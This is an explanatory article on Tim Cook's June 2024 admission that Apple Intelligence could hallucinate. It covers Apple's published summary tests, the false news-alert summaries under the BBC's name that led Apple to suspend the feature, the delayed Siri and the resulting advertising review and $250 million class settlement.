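# Tim Cook on AI hallucinations and the reliability of Apple Intelligence

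## What Cook said in June 2024

Apple Intelligence is a set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. Apple announced it on 10 June 2024, in the opening keynote of WWDC, its annual developer conference. Tim Cook was then Apple's chief executive; John Ternus succeeded him on 1 September 2026, according to Axios's *Tim Cook's legacy hinges on Apple's AI bet* (2026). The Washington Post columnist Josh Tyrangiel interviewed Cook on the day of the keynote, according to BGR's *Tim Cook isn’t confident Apple can stop AI hallucinations* (2024), and the Post published the interview the next day. Tyrangiel asked Cook how confident he was that the new features would not hallucinate. Cook replied that his confidence was short of 100 percent and that he would never claim otherwise.

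A hallucination is false or invented output that an AI model presents as if it were true. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, uses the word for cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) found that only 35 percent of recent papers on the subject define it by confident error. A broader definition suits Apple's case better, because many of its features condense text the user already has. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, includes output that seems credible but is unfaithful to the source text. For example, an AI summary of an email might read well and show no sign of doubt but give Thursday as the day of a team meeting announced for Tuesday. More notorious cases involve pure invention. Rappler's *Tim Cook says Apple Intelligence not completely spared from AI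 hallucinations* recalled a study in which 30 percent of the references that ChatGPT supplied for ophthalmology abstracts were fake.

### What Apple announced

Apple (2024) described the features in a press release on the day of the keynote. Writing Tools would rewrite, proofread and summarize text almost anywhere a user could type. Mail would show a summary of each message instead of its opening lines, and the Lock Screen would show notification summaries, short AI-written digests of one or more alerts. Other tools would make images and custom emoji. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would draw on the user's own messages, mail and calendar to answer questions such as when a parent's flight was due to land. Apple planned to release a free beta in US English that autumn, with some features following over the next year.

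A request could go to one of three places. Apple's models on the device came first, and an index of the user's photos, files and messages would supply them with relevant items. If the job needed more computing power, the device would send the relevant data to larger Apple models on the company's servers, an arrangement Apple named Private Cloud Compute. ChatGPT was for composing new text and for requests that called for broad knowledge of the world, such as menu ideas for a dinner. Siri would ask permission before passing anything to OpenAI. Some early coverage confused Private Cloud Compute with ChatGPT. TechRadar's *I would never claim that it’s 100%* said that ChatGPT handled whatever needed a cloud server. The distinction affects how to read Cook's answer, because a false statement delivered through Siri might come from Apple's model or OpenAI's, and Tyrangiel asked only about "Apple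 Intelligence".

Nobody on stage brought up hallucinations. 512 Pixels' *WWDC24* noted at the time that they went unmentioned even in the demonstration of ChatGPT. In the transcript of Apple's *Keynote (ASL)*, Cook introduces the AI segment by saying that the technology has to be powerful, intuitive, deeply integrated, grounded in the user's personal context and private, but he doesn't list accuracy. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, closed the segment by promising "personal intelligence you can rely on at work, home, and everywhere in between". Apart from the word "beta", the press release has no caveat about errors either. Goldman (2024), in *Apple’s big AI announcements were all about AI*, wrote that evening for Fortune that Apple had given few details on how it would deal with "inevitable hallucinations".

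### The answer to the Washington Post

Rappler quotes Tyrangiel as asking, "What's your confidence that Apple Intelligence will not hallucinate?" 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook* and several other outlets printed Cook's five-sentence answer in full.

He began, "It's not 100 percent." Taken literally, this concedes very little, because no informed person could have claimed full confidence that a widely used language model would never hallucinate. If each output has a probability *p* of being false, and errors are independent, the chance that *n* outputs contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Apple put Siri's traffic at 1.5 billion voice requests a day. At that volume, an error rate of one in a million would still produce about 1,500 false answers daily, and the chance of a day without one would be effectively zero. Apple Intelligence would start with far fewer users than Siri had, since it needed an iPhone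 15 Pro or a recent iPad or Mac, but the conclusion holds for a much smaller *n*. Cook gave no figure for *p*, which is what a customer would want to know.

The word "it" is also ambiguous. Tyrangiel had asked about confidence, so "not 100 percent" should describe how sure Cook was, but many readers will have taken it to mean that Apple's answers were right slightly less than 100 percent of the time. On either reading, Cook ruled out 100 percent but didn't say how far below it the figure was.

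Next he said, "I think we have done everything that we know to do." This is a claim about Apple's effort, measured against what Apple itself knew, so an outsider cannot check it. It would also be true of a company that knew of only a few precautions and took them all. Cook gave one example of what Apple had done, "thinking very deeply about the readiness of the technology". He did not mention testing here, though he is sometimes described as vouching for Apple's testing at this point in the interview. In the passages that the press quoted, the word "tested" appears once, when Cook is talking about Apple's values.

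On the afternoon of the keynote, John Giannandrea, who led machine learning at Apple, told an invited audience that the company had trained and tested its models very thoroughly, according to heise online's *Apple Intelligence*. Apple also described trials with deliberately provocative prompts in a technical essay, which heise online's *Tim Cook* mentioned alongside the Post interview. Cook did not mention tests, though he may have had this work in mind. His answer rests on a judgement about readiness, which a company can reach with a great deal of measurement or with little.

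Cook limited his claim of readiness to "the areas that we're using it in", and this qualification is the most informative part of his answer. He was vouching for Apple's choice of tasks, not for generative AI in general. Giannandrea had made the same argument at greater length, saying that Apple had planned the functions so that the known weaknesses of AI would not come into play. According to heise online, Federighi compared the policy to not putting a teenager at the controls of a big plane.

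This policy makes sense. A badly drawn emoji harms no one, and someone who asks for a proofread can review each suggested change and reject it. The argument is weaker for summaries, because people use them to avoid reading the original and so have no chance to catch mistakes. It is even weaker for a spoken answer about a flight. Cook did not say which areas he thought were ready and which were only nearly ready, or whether "the areas" included ChatGPT's answers.

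"So I am confident it will be very high quality," he went on, inferring the result from the effort. This was a forecast, because the public had not yet used the features. "Quality" can cover fluency, tone, speed and usefulness, and a summary may do well on all of those while giving the wrong day for a meeting. Reliability is narrower. It is how consistently a system gives correct output across all the uses people make of it, and Cook made no prediction about that.

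Cook finished by repeating the concession, "in all honesty", and added, "I would never claim that it's 100 percent." This was a promise about his own claims, which he could keep whether Apple Intelligence went wrong once in a million outputs or once in five. He gave no error rate and no test for judging the features later. He also didn't say whether Apple would correct a false summary, warn people about it or withdraw the feature that produced it.

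Few chief executives would give error rates in a short press interview, and Cook deserves some credit for volunteering that the product had limits on the day Apple invited customers to "rely on" it. Hamish Hector at TechRadar thought the remark realistic, coming soon after Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in its search results, had produced a run of wrong and bizarre replies. Hector hoped that Siri would also acknowledge its limits and say when it did not know an answer. BGR's headline was harsher and left out the half of Cook's answer in which he expressed confidence.

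### Values, OpenAI and a "parade of horribles"

The rest of the interview suggests that Cook saw the main risk as one to privacy. Tyrangiel asked whether the move into AI had tested what Apple stands for, and Cook said it had not, as the company had gone in with its values fixed. In the longer quotation at 512 Pixels, he goes on to say that the size of the language models forced Apple to do some of the work outside the device, which required "a level of invention on the cloud". He conceded in the same conversation that the technology could make things up, but in the published excerpts he does not treat truthfulness as another value it strained.

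Cook gave similar reasons for choosing OpenAI. He said customers sometimes wanted "something with world knowledge", and Apple had "considered everything and everyone". Apple was starting with OpenAI because "they're best" today, and it expected to add other companies. MacStories' *Interview Roundup* quotes him as also liking some of what OpenAI had done on privacy, such as not tracking IP addresses. Cook did not explain what ChatGPT was best at. Apple evidently saw some risk of error, since its software was to attach a note to ChatGPT's replies saying they might be wrong. When Tyrangiel asked whether he trusted the judgement of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Cook answered only that the choice was in the best interest of Apple's users.

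Near the end, Cook called himself a fan of what AI could do for people, "subject to keeping the rails on it appropriately", according to the fuller text in AppleInsider's *Tim Cook spills the beans on Apple Intelligence's use of OpenAI*. He said he knew that "there's also a parade of horribles that can occur", so Apple was committed to being "thoughtful". Lawyers use "parade of horribles" for a list of the terrible consequences a decision might have. Cook didn't name any, so it is unclear whether he had false summaries in mind. 9to5Mac credited Apple Intelligence with "guardrails" in its headline, but none of the remarks it quotes describes one.

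### The Brownlee interview

Cook also spoke that week with several YouTube presenters, including Marques Brownlee, a consumer technology reviewer with about 19 million subscribers. Laptop Mag's *Generative AI was never off the table* dates their interview to Wednesday, 12 June, which is probably the day it went online. Brownlee opens by mentioning "the WWDC keynote today", according to the third-party transcript in Coconote's *Interview with Tim Cook on Apple and AI*, so he must have recorded it on the Monday.

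People have since attributed the "100 percent" remark to this video, but Cook does not make it there. Brownlee does not ask about hallucinations, and Cook does not bring them up. He comes closest at the start, when Brownlee asks how Apple defines AI. Cook points to the machine learning behind crash detection and fall detection on the Apple Watch, calls generative AI a new opportunity and acknowledges that it is "not without downside". He then says that Apple approaches it thoughtfully and calls privacy a "very key tenet" of the company's work on AI.

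Brownlee did press Cook on an older statement, from the singer Dua Lipa's podcast in November 2023. He quoted Cook as saying that if AI could be used for nefarious things, Apple would not go down that road. The wording is slightly different in the published extract, Service95's *We Ask Tim Cook* (2023), where Cook was talking about Apple's products and people who might misuse them. He said that Apple thinks hard about what customers will do with the things it makes, and stays away where those "can be used for nefarious reasons". In the same conversation he said generative AI could be life-changing, for instance in helping to diagnose a health problem, and called for regulation.

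Brownlee told Cook that he had taken the remark to mean generative AI was off the table, and asked what had changed. "Generative AI was never off the table," Cook replied. He said Apple had pursued it thoughtfully and had "implemented it in ways that are less likely to create issues". This resembles what he told the Post about choosing the right areas and is equally vague, since he did not say less likely than what. The subject had also shifted. Nefarious use requires bad intentions, but a hallucination can mislead a user when everyone involved means well, so a company could prevent all malicious use and still ship a feature that gets people's messages wrong.

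Brownlee asked, "How so?", which gave Cook his best chance in either interview to explain what Apple had done about errors. Cook talked instead about personal context and privacy, which he called a fundamental human right that Apple would protect without waiting for legislation. He also said Apple had built the features into apps people already used, so that they would not have to think about using AI. When Brownlee moved on to Private Cloud Compute, Cook explained that it was separate from the arrangement with OpenAI, where the user would make "a conscious decision" every time. They later discussed screen time and Cook's legacy.

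Nobody asked Cook about hallucinations here, so it would be unfair to say he dodged the subject. About a week later, Brownlee said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marques Brownlee (MKBHD) About Being a YouTube Star* that Apple does not give interviews with Cook for their own sake and has "an incentive to have positive messages out there".

### Privacy and accuracy

Privacy concerns who can see a person's data and what they may do with it, while accuracy concerns whether the output is true, or faithful to its source. A system can have either without the other. "Safe and secure does not necessarily mean accurate," Goldman wrote on the day of the launch. When asked about the parent's flight, Siri might read the email on the phone, send nothing to anyone and still announce the wrong arrival time. A company that stored every query on its own servers and mined them for advertising might get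 the time right.

Apple's language made privacy and accuracy easy to confuse. Federighi told the keynote audience that outside experts would be able to inspect the code running on Apple's servers, and that this "unlocks intelligence you can trust". Those experts could confirm that the servers do not keep a user's messages, but not that a summary of those messages is correct.

Cook's answer to Brownlee has some merit, because personal context does affect accuracy. A model given the relevant email does not have to guess the flight number, and supplying source text in this way is a common method of reducing hallucinations. But a model can still misread the texts it receives or combine them wrongly, and the mistakes then concern the user's own family and appointments.

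The other two parts of his answer, on-device processing and deep integration, may even make the problem worse. Keeping a request on the phone protects the user's data, but it also limits the size of the model that handles it, and Federighi acknowledged in the keynote that some requests need models "larger than what fits in your pocket". Deep integration puts generated text in front of people who haven't chosen to consult a chatbot. People who consult ChatGPT know that a chatbot is answering, but someone who glances at a Lock Screen has less reason to wonder whether the sender or the machine wrote the words there.

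## How Apple tested its models and warned users before release

The idea that Cook vouched for Apple's testing comes from paraphrases in the press. Wccftech's *Tim Cook Says Despite Advancements In AI, We Cannot Claim That Apple* (2024), for example, reported that he had "reiterated the company's heed to testing", and UNIKO's Hardware (2024), a Chinese-language site, carried the same paraphrase. The mistake is understandable, because Apple did test its models and its researchers published a fair amount about how. Apple published a research post in June (Apple, 2024) and a technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, on 29 July. Most of what is publicly known about the work behind "everything that we know to do" comes from these two documents.

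### How Apple built the summaries

Both documents use summaries of emails, messages and notifications as their main example. The on-device model, which has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), wrote these summaries on the phone. Apple found that the model was good at summarizing in general, but that it was hard to get summaries in the exact form its designers wanted. The researchers therefore trained adapters, small modules added to the model's layers that specialize it for one task without changing its original parameters. An adapter takes up tens of megabytes, and the phone can swap one for another as the task changes. The June post describes adapters designed for the different requirements of the three kinds of summary, while the July report describes a single adapter trained on a mix of all three.

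The adapters also had to restore quality lost when Apple compressed the model to an average of 3.7 bits per parameter to fit it into a phone's memory. Apple first trained what it calls an accuracy-recovery adapter, then built the summary adapter on top of it. "Accuracy" here means performance close to that of the uncompressed model, so a perfect recovery would also bring back that model's mistakes.

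Apple gathered texts from public datasets, outside vendors and its own staff, and used its larger server model to write example summaries for training. Automatic filters then discarded most of the summaries. Some filters checked length, format and voice. Others used a model to assess harder criteria such as entailment, meaning whether the summary follows from the source text. The entailment filter directly targets hallucination, but it relies on a model's judgement, and any false summary it missed was used to train the small model.

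The researchers also found that the on-device model tended to answer questions or follow instructions in a text instead of summarizing them. If a colleague's email asked which city should host the next meeting, for example, the "summary" might have named one. Apple added many such texts to the training data, paired with summaries by the server model, which did not have this problem. Apple's work on this source of false summaries before release supports Cook's claim of effort better than anything he told the Post. The report does not give a figure for how often the problem remained.

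### What the graders found

Apple tested 750 responses for each kind of summary, according to the June post. It chose texts similar to those the features would handle in use, varying their length and including both single items and stacks of several. The graders were full-time Apple employees with degrees in writing-related subjects, and they had to pass training before starting. Each grader saw the specification, the original text and the summary, and rated the summary "good", "neutral" or "poor" on five dimensions.

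Composition covered grammar, spelling, brevity and general readability. Comprehensiveness covered whether the summary included the essential points and anything the user needed to do. Groundedness was the criterion closest to hallucination, since a summary lost marks for details that were exaggerated, inferred, inaccurate or invented. The other two criteria were harmfulness and whether the summary followed instructions on style and format. A summary was rated good overall only if it was good on all five criteria, and poor overall if it was poor on any of them.

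| Kind of summary | Good on all five | Poor on at least one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 71.3% | 7.2% | 21.5% |
| Message | 63.0% | 15.9% | 21.1% |
| Notification | 74.9% | 10.0% | 15.1% |

These shares describe the on-device model with its summary adapter as of July 2024. Apple updated the charts in its June post to match, so the numbers are later than Cook's interview, and Apple may have changed the model again before the autumn release. Of the four models Apple compared, the one with the adapter had the highest share of good summaries in all three categories. Google's Gemma-7B, a freely available model more than twice the size, did better on one measure, the share of poor email summaries, which was 4.5 percent.

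A summary could be rated poor for bad grammar or for leaving something out, so the results do not show that one notification summary in ten was false. Apple did not publish the groundedness scores separately, but any summary that was poor on groundedness was poor overall, so at most 10.0 percent of notification summaries and 15.9 percent of message summaries were poor on groundedness. The true figures could be far lower. Smaller inaccuracies may also have earned a "neutral", in which case they are counted in the last column.

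Even so, the table's figures are more specific than Cook's phrase "very high quality." By Apple's strict standard, a quarter of notification summaries and more than a third of message summaries fell short in at least one respect. Customers who had seen those figures would have understood "short of 100 percent" differently.

Apple's 2026 post on the third generation of its models is less informative on this point. Apple lists truthfulness among the qualities its in-house graders assess, but reports the results mainly as preferences. Graders preferred the new small on-device model on 45.6 percent of prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 23.3 percent, but a model can be preferred by that margin and still make many mistakes.

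### What a sample of 750 can establish

If, hypothetically, the graders had found no false summaries among 750, the true error rate could still have been as high as about 0.4 percent, or one in 250, at 95 percent confidence. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)⁷⁵⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.4 percent. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives the same limit by dividing three by the number of trials (3/750 = 0.4 percent). Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 summaries without an error.

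In a second illustration of why such small rates matter, the error rate is 0.1 percent and a user receives 50 summaries a day. That user would get 18,250 summaries a year, about 18 of them false, and might never notice most of the false ones. Ten million such users would receive a total of 500,000 false summaries a day. Most customers could therefore be content with the feature while embarrassing examples appeared in public every day. Both the error rate and the number of users are assumptions, and Apple has not published an actual error rate.

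The arithmetic also holds only if the test resembles real use, and Cook knew from experience that a mismatch can cause serious problems. In April 2026 he called the 2012 launch of Apple Maps his "first really big mistake" as chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *Tim Cook Regrets Maps Flub, Sees Apple Watch as Proudest Work* (2026). He said Apple had thought the app was ready because "we were testing more of local kind of stuff". The app gave people wrong directions in much of the world. For the summaries, Apple drew on public, licensed and in-house datasets and tried to simulate real inputs. Only Apple could judge how closely these matched the contents of people's phones.

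Testing a model on different texts can produce different results. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's on-device model on 900 ambiguous social scenarios and found that its summaries invented an association in 15 percent of them. Google's Gemma3-1B, a third of the size, did so in 6 percent. As AppleInsider pointed out, the researchers wrote these scenarios to probe for bias, and ordinary messages may not contain the same ambiguities. The 15 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often this happens in everyday notifications, but the gap between the two models suggests that Apple's had a weakness that a smaller model largely avoided.

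Outsiders have had mixed success in reproducing Apple's more general scores. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that the server model scored noticeably lower than in Apple's published benchmarks when the testers gave it five worked examples with each question. Its scores were closer to Apple's when the testers gave no examples and had the model reason step by step. The researchers suspect that differences in configuration and set-up explain the gap, which is plausible because Apple had not stated how it prompted the model for its 2025 figures.

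### Adversarial prompts and lost nuance

Apple also tested its models with more than a thousand adversarial prompts, written to provoke bad answers on harmful content, sensitive topics and factuality. The researchers removed prompts that earlier versions had consistently handled well. Human graders found violations in 7.5 percent of the on-device model's answers and 6.3 percent of the server model's. In June, heise online reported a figure of 6.6 percent for the server model. Every rival in the July comparison had a violation rate of at least 13.6 percent.

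These percentages combine factual errors with offensive and dangerous content, and the prompts were deliberately harder than everyday requests, so the figures are not hallucination rates either. Apple acknowledged the benchmark's limits. Most of the safety work in the technical report concerns harm. Apple ran separate guardrail models on inputs and outputs to catch potentially harmful material. Such a filter would not catch a summary that puts a dentist's appointment on the wrong day, because the text contains nothing harmful.

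The same distinction applies to Apple's statement in the June post that its summarization adapter "did not amplify sensitive content in over 99%" of targeted adversarial examples. The figure measures how often the summaries avoided making sensitive content worse, not how often they were accurate. A summary could pass that test and still get names and dates wrong.

Just before giving that figure, Apple conceded that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance or other details in ways that are undesirable". This is the most candid sentence in either document about the risk to ordinary users. Leaving out a detail can mislead a reader as much as inventing one. If a friend writes "I'll come if the trains are running" and the Lock Screen shows "Will come", the reader will think the friend has promised to come. Apple didn't say how often this happened, but it had identified the problem in writing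 months before the false news summaries that drew complaints after release.

### Warnings and written instructions

The clearest warning in the 2024 design was about another company's product, ChatGPT. Its replies in Siri carried the note "Check important info for mistakes", according to Android Authority's *Siri gets a free ChatGPT boost* (2024). This is sensible advice, though it doesn't tell users which information is important or where to check it. Apple's own summaries had no equivalent sentence at first. Heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* describes their only label as a small icon, an arrow with two lines of text. The omission is odd, because a summary is much easier to check than a chatbot's answer. Users can open the original with one tap, but they need to know there is a reason to look.

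Apple also put a safeguard in its prompts, the written instructions that its software gives its models along with the user's text. In August 2024 a Reddit user found a set of these prompts in a test version of macOS 15.1, and MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta* (2024) printed several of them. One told the model to improve a draft email reply and keep it within 50 words, and included the lines "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." Quartz's *Apple's AI is a far cry from Tim Cook's goal* reported the same wording, citing Ars Technica, and presented it as a sign of how thin the protection was.

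An instruction like "do not hallucinate" can help, but it cannot guarantee accuracy. A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word based on all the text it has been given and has written so far, so the instruction may make cautious phrasing more likely. It does not supply missing facts or check the finished reply against the email. Apple's models did not always follow much simpler instructions. On IFEval, a public test with instructions about things like length and format, the on-device model without adapters met every requirement in only 79.3 percent of prompts.

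Heise online's *AI* reported that commentators drew a comparison with another instruction in Apple's prompts, which told the model to output only valid JSON, a strict data format. The model may get that wrong too, but ordinary software can check whether the JSON is valid and prompt the model again until it is. Software has no comparably simple test for whether a sentence is true. AppleInsider (2024) likewise concluded that the prompts would make hallucination less likely but would not prevent it.

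Another prompt told the model behind Memories, a feature that makes short films from a user's photos, not to write anything sad. This instruction had already failed in practice. According to Quartz, the tool refused when a journalist at The Verge asked for "images of sadness", but it made a video when he asked for one of people in mourning, and included a photo of a dead grasshopper.

Apple had other defences against hallucination besides the two sentences. The software developer Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, noted that Apple may have been using prompts and adapters together, since an adapter can be tuned to a particular prompt. The mail feature's design also included a better precaution. Before drafting a reply, the model was to pick out the questions in the incoming email and offer the user short answers to choose from. According to the prompt, this was meant to reduce hallucination.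 If someone asks whether Thursday suits, the user taps yes or no, so the model does not have to guess.

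## What happened after release, 2024 to 2026

Apple released the first Apple Intelligence features in the autumn of 2024, and customers could then compare them with Cook's forecast. The features included notification summaries, some of which were false. The more personal Siri from the keynote did not arrive until 2026. This was a failure of delivery rather than accuracy, although Apple's reason for the delay was that the new Siri did not work well enough.

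### False headlines under publishers' names

Apple Intelligence launched in the United Kingdom on 11 December 2024, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple faces pressure to drop AI news summaries after false headline*. That same week, an iPhone displayed a notification attributed to BBC News that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom prosecutors had charged with murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, was alive and in custody. The BBC had not reported that he shot himself, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

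The feature's design made the mistake look like the BBC's. When an app sends several alerts, the iPhone can replace them with one summary. Apple's model shortens each alert to a few words, and the results appear under the app's name, separated by semicolons. Only a small icon indicated that the BBC had not written this summary. The other two items in it, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so a reader who already knew those stories had good reason to believe the one about Mangione.

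Grouping also gives the model more chances to make an error. If each item had, say, an independent 1 percent chance of being false, a summary of three items would contain at least one false statement about 3 percent of the time.

It was also hard for the BBC to catch the error, because the phone generated the summary after the BBC had sent the alerts, and the result could depend on which alerts had accumulated on that phone. Editors could not see or correct Apple's summary, although they could correct their own headline.

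A similar error had already appeared in the United States on 21 November, when a summary of three New York Times articles included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The article was about an arrest warrant that the International Criminal Court had issued for the Israeli prime minister. Apple had conceded in June that its summaries occasionally removed "important nuance", and this one lost the distinction between a warrant and an arrest. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* describes two more false alerts. One named Luke Littler as winner of the PDC World Darts Championship hours before the event, and the other announced that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

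Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because they became known through screenshots that people posted or sent in, and people share a false report of an arrest more readily than an accurate summary. Some of the evidence is also second-hand. A ProPublica journalist drew attention to the Netanyahu alert on Bluesky, but BBC News could not independently verify the screenshot, and the New York Times declined to comment. Users could report bad summaries from their phones, so Apple had better information than anyone else, but it did not disclose how many reports it had received.

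### From complaint to suspension

The BBC complained to Apple and asked it to fix the problem. Apple declined to comment. Petros Iosifidis, a professor of media policy at City University in London, told the BBC he could see the pressure to get to market first but was surprised that Apple had put its name on such a "demonstrably half-baked product".

The following week, Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, called for Apple to remove the feature. Vincent Berthier, who heads its technology desk, argued that AIs are "probability machines" and that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice". Britain's National Union of Journalists also wanted the summaries removed. Berthier's argument goes too far if it rules out any tool that can make errors, since human sub-editors also write wrong headlines. But an editor is accountable for a headline and can correct it, whereas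 Apple's software put its guesses under the BBC's name without the BBC's agreement, and some of the damage was to the BBC's reputation.

Apple first responded in early January 2025 by promising an update that would label automatic summaries more clearly. It said it did not plan to suspend the feature. With such a label, readers would have known that the summary was automatic, but they would still have had to open the original alert to find out whether Mangione had shot himself.

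About a week later, Apple changed course. It said in a statement, which Silicon UK quotes from the Guardian, that its next software update would make summaries for news and entertainment apps "temporarily unavailable". Apple promised to restore them in a future update but gave no date. It was working on a version with italic text and a warning about possible errors. The BBC welcomed the decision.

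In June 2024 Cook had vouched for the technology's readiness in "the areas that we're using it in", and Apple had now suspended its use in one of them. The suspension did not cover summaries of personal messages and email, although mistakes had been reported there too. An error in a summary of a friend's text is less likely to make the news than a misquoted publisher, because only the sender and recipient are in a position to notice it, and a publisher can complain to the press.

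### Testing the model with ambiguous texts

AI Forensics provided more systematic evidence about the summaries in February 2026. Apple's on-device model invented associations in 15 percent of the group's ambiguous social scenarios, and 72 percent of those associations followed a social stereotype.

A larger test used about 70,000 workplace scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to more than one person. If a text says, "The surgeon spoke to the nurse before her shift ended," the shift could be either person's, and a faithful summary would keep that ambiguity. Apple's model linked the pronoun to a specific profession in 77 percent of its summaries, and 67 percent of those choices matched gender stereotypes. About half of all the summaries therefore added a stereotyped detail that was not in the source.

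The group also had the model summarize 200 generated news stories that differed in the ethnicity of the main character. The summaries mentioned ethnicity 53 percent of the time when the character was White, 64 percent when Black and more than 80 percent when Hispanic or Asian. A check for invented facts would miss this disparity, because summaries can differ in which true details they keep without stating anything false.

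The 77 percent and 15 percent figures both come from deliberately ambiguous texts, so neither is an everyday error rate. In these tests, when a text left something unclear, Apple Intelligence often filled in an answer without indicating in the summary that it had done so.

### The Siri that did not arrive

Apple's 2024 releases did not include Siri's promised ability to draw on personal messages and mail, understand what was on the screen and act inside apps. In March 2025 Apple admitted that the work was "going to take us longer than we thought" and said it expected to deliver the features "in the coming year". TidBITS (2025), a long-running Apple newsletter, took this to mean the features had slipped from that year's operating systems to the next. Its writer was neither surprised nor upset, having treated the features as something to believe in only after seeing them work.

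A week later, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported leaked details of an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, the executive in charge of Siri, explained the decision. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Walker said the delay was due to quality and that the technology worked properly only "two-thirds to 80%" of the time. At that rate, someone who made five requests a day would have averaged at least one failure a day. The figure is closer to a measure of reliability than anything Cook gave the Post, but it is not a hallucination rate, because a request can also fail when Siri does nothing or opens the wrong app.

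In June 2025, Craig Federighi told the Wall Street Journal that the new Siri "didn't converge in a way, quality-wise, that we needed it to", according to Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026). Engineers say that software converges when successive fixes bring it closer to being good enough to release. Federighi meant that Siri had stopped getting closer, so Apple decided to rebuild its underlying design.

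On this evidence, the delay counts partly in Apple's favour. Walker told staff that the features were not ready for the public, even though competitors might have launched them as they were. A company with a quality standard should hold back an assistant that fails at least one time in five. Apple had been less strict with news summaries, which it released and then withdrew. Its mistake with Siri came before the delay, when it advertised an assistant it could not yet make work.

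### The advertising review and the lawsuit

The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, published its findings on Apple's claims in April 2025. The law firm Loeb & Loeb describes the case in *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*. Apple had placed an "Available Now" banner above descriptions of several features, including the new Siri, that it released in stages or had not yet released. The division found that footnotes did not adequately qualify the banner and recommended that Apple change or drop several claims. The division's decisions are not binding, but Apple took down a video demonstration involved in the case.

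The *Landsheft v Apple settlement agreement* (2026) dates iPhone buyers' first court filing against Apple to 19 March 2025, less than two weeks after the company announced the delay. The buyers alleged that Apple had used Siri features that did not exist to sell them phones. On 5 May 2026 their lawyers asked the court to approve a $250 million settlement, in which Apple "denies having engaged in any wrongdoing", according to the plaintiffs' firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy (2026).

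The case concerned features that buyers did not receive, not hallucinations. *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment*, an Associated Press report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes Apple as saying it settled claims about "the availability of two additional features". Payment depends on having bought an eligible iPhone in the United States between 10 June 2024, the day of the keynote, and 29 March 2025, not on having seen a false summary. About 37 million devices are covered.

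To estimate the buyers' loss, their lawyers commissioned a survey, which attributed 5.5 percent of the phone's price to the marketing of the improved Siri. At an average price of about $1,110, this comes to $61 a phone, or roughly $2.26 billion for the whole class, about nine times the settlement. Apple was prepared to argue that it had told customers the features would come in stages, that it had delivered many of them, and that people buy iPhones for many other reasons. It also argued that any loss disappears once a software update supplies the missing feature. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether delivering a feature later makes up for advertising it before it was available.

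A federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026. Five of the named plaintiffs had objected that it did not distinguish between class members whose claims differed greatly in value. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the judge disagreed, reasoning that the Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone. The order sets a presumptive payment of $25 a device and a cap of $95, which the court thought claimants were unlikely to reach. Under the order's timetable, the claims period ended at the end of November 2026. The final hearing is due on 29 September 2027, and nobody can be paid before final approval.

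*Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple’s Misleading AI Claims* (Mealey's, 2026) gives an estimate of $70 million for the lawyers' share. The remaining $180 million would cover the standard $25 payment on about 7.2 million phones. That is less than a fifth of the eligible phones, so the settlement can cover that payment only if most owners do not claim.

### Siri AI

Apple turned to Google for its second attempt. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Google and Apple (2026) said that the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models". Apple had decided that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation". Cook had similarly said of OpenAI in 2024 that "they're best", but neither remark included an error rate for the models.

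Better models did not immediately make Siri reliable. In February, Apple employees testing the new Siri found that it sometimes failed to process requests properly or took too long to respond, according to MacRumors' *New Siri Runs Into Problems, Features Could Be Pushed to iOS 26.5* (2026). A later test version had all the promised features, but some were unreliable and there were "problems with accuracy". The same kinds of faults had held Siri back a year earlier.

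Apple (2026) announced the result, Siri AI, on 8 June, at Cook's last developer conference as chief executive. It can search a user's messages, mail and photos, answer questions from the web, respond to what is on the screen and take actions across apps. Fortune (2026) said Apple was delivering the improvements it had first promised in 2024. Agence France-Presse, in Geo News' *Apple tries again on AI, turns to Google for help* (2026), reported that Apple was using a version of Gemini instead of anything it had developed itself. That probably overstates Google's role, since the joint statement describes Apple models built on Google's, and Apple lists several, some designed for its own chips. The most capable one runs on Nvidia processors in Google's cloud.

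The announcement treats errors much as the 2024 press release did. It mentions accuracy only for dictation, where Apple promised "a major boost". The only warning that Siri AI may give a wrong answer is the statement that users would get it "as a beta". That label is a fair warning that the software is unfinished and something may go wrong, but it doesn't specify which answers users should double-check, such as restaurant recommendations or flight times.

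Early users had problems with Siri AI. The headline of PhoneArena's *Siri AI disappoints so far* lists missed appointments, wrong answers and slow replies. Gizmodo's reviewer, who used test versions daily for just over a month, was far more enthusiastic. Siri AI correctly found his London flight details, the sort of request Apple had used to advertise the personal Siri two years earlier. It also worked out from his notes and messages what food his girlfriend liked.

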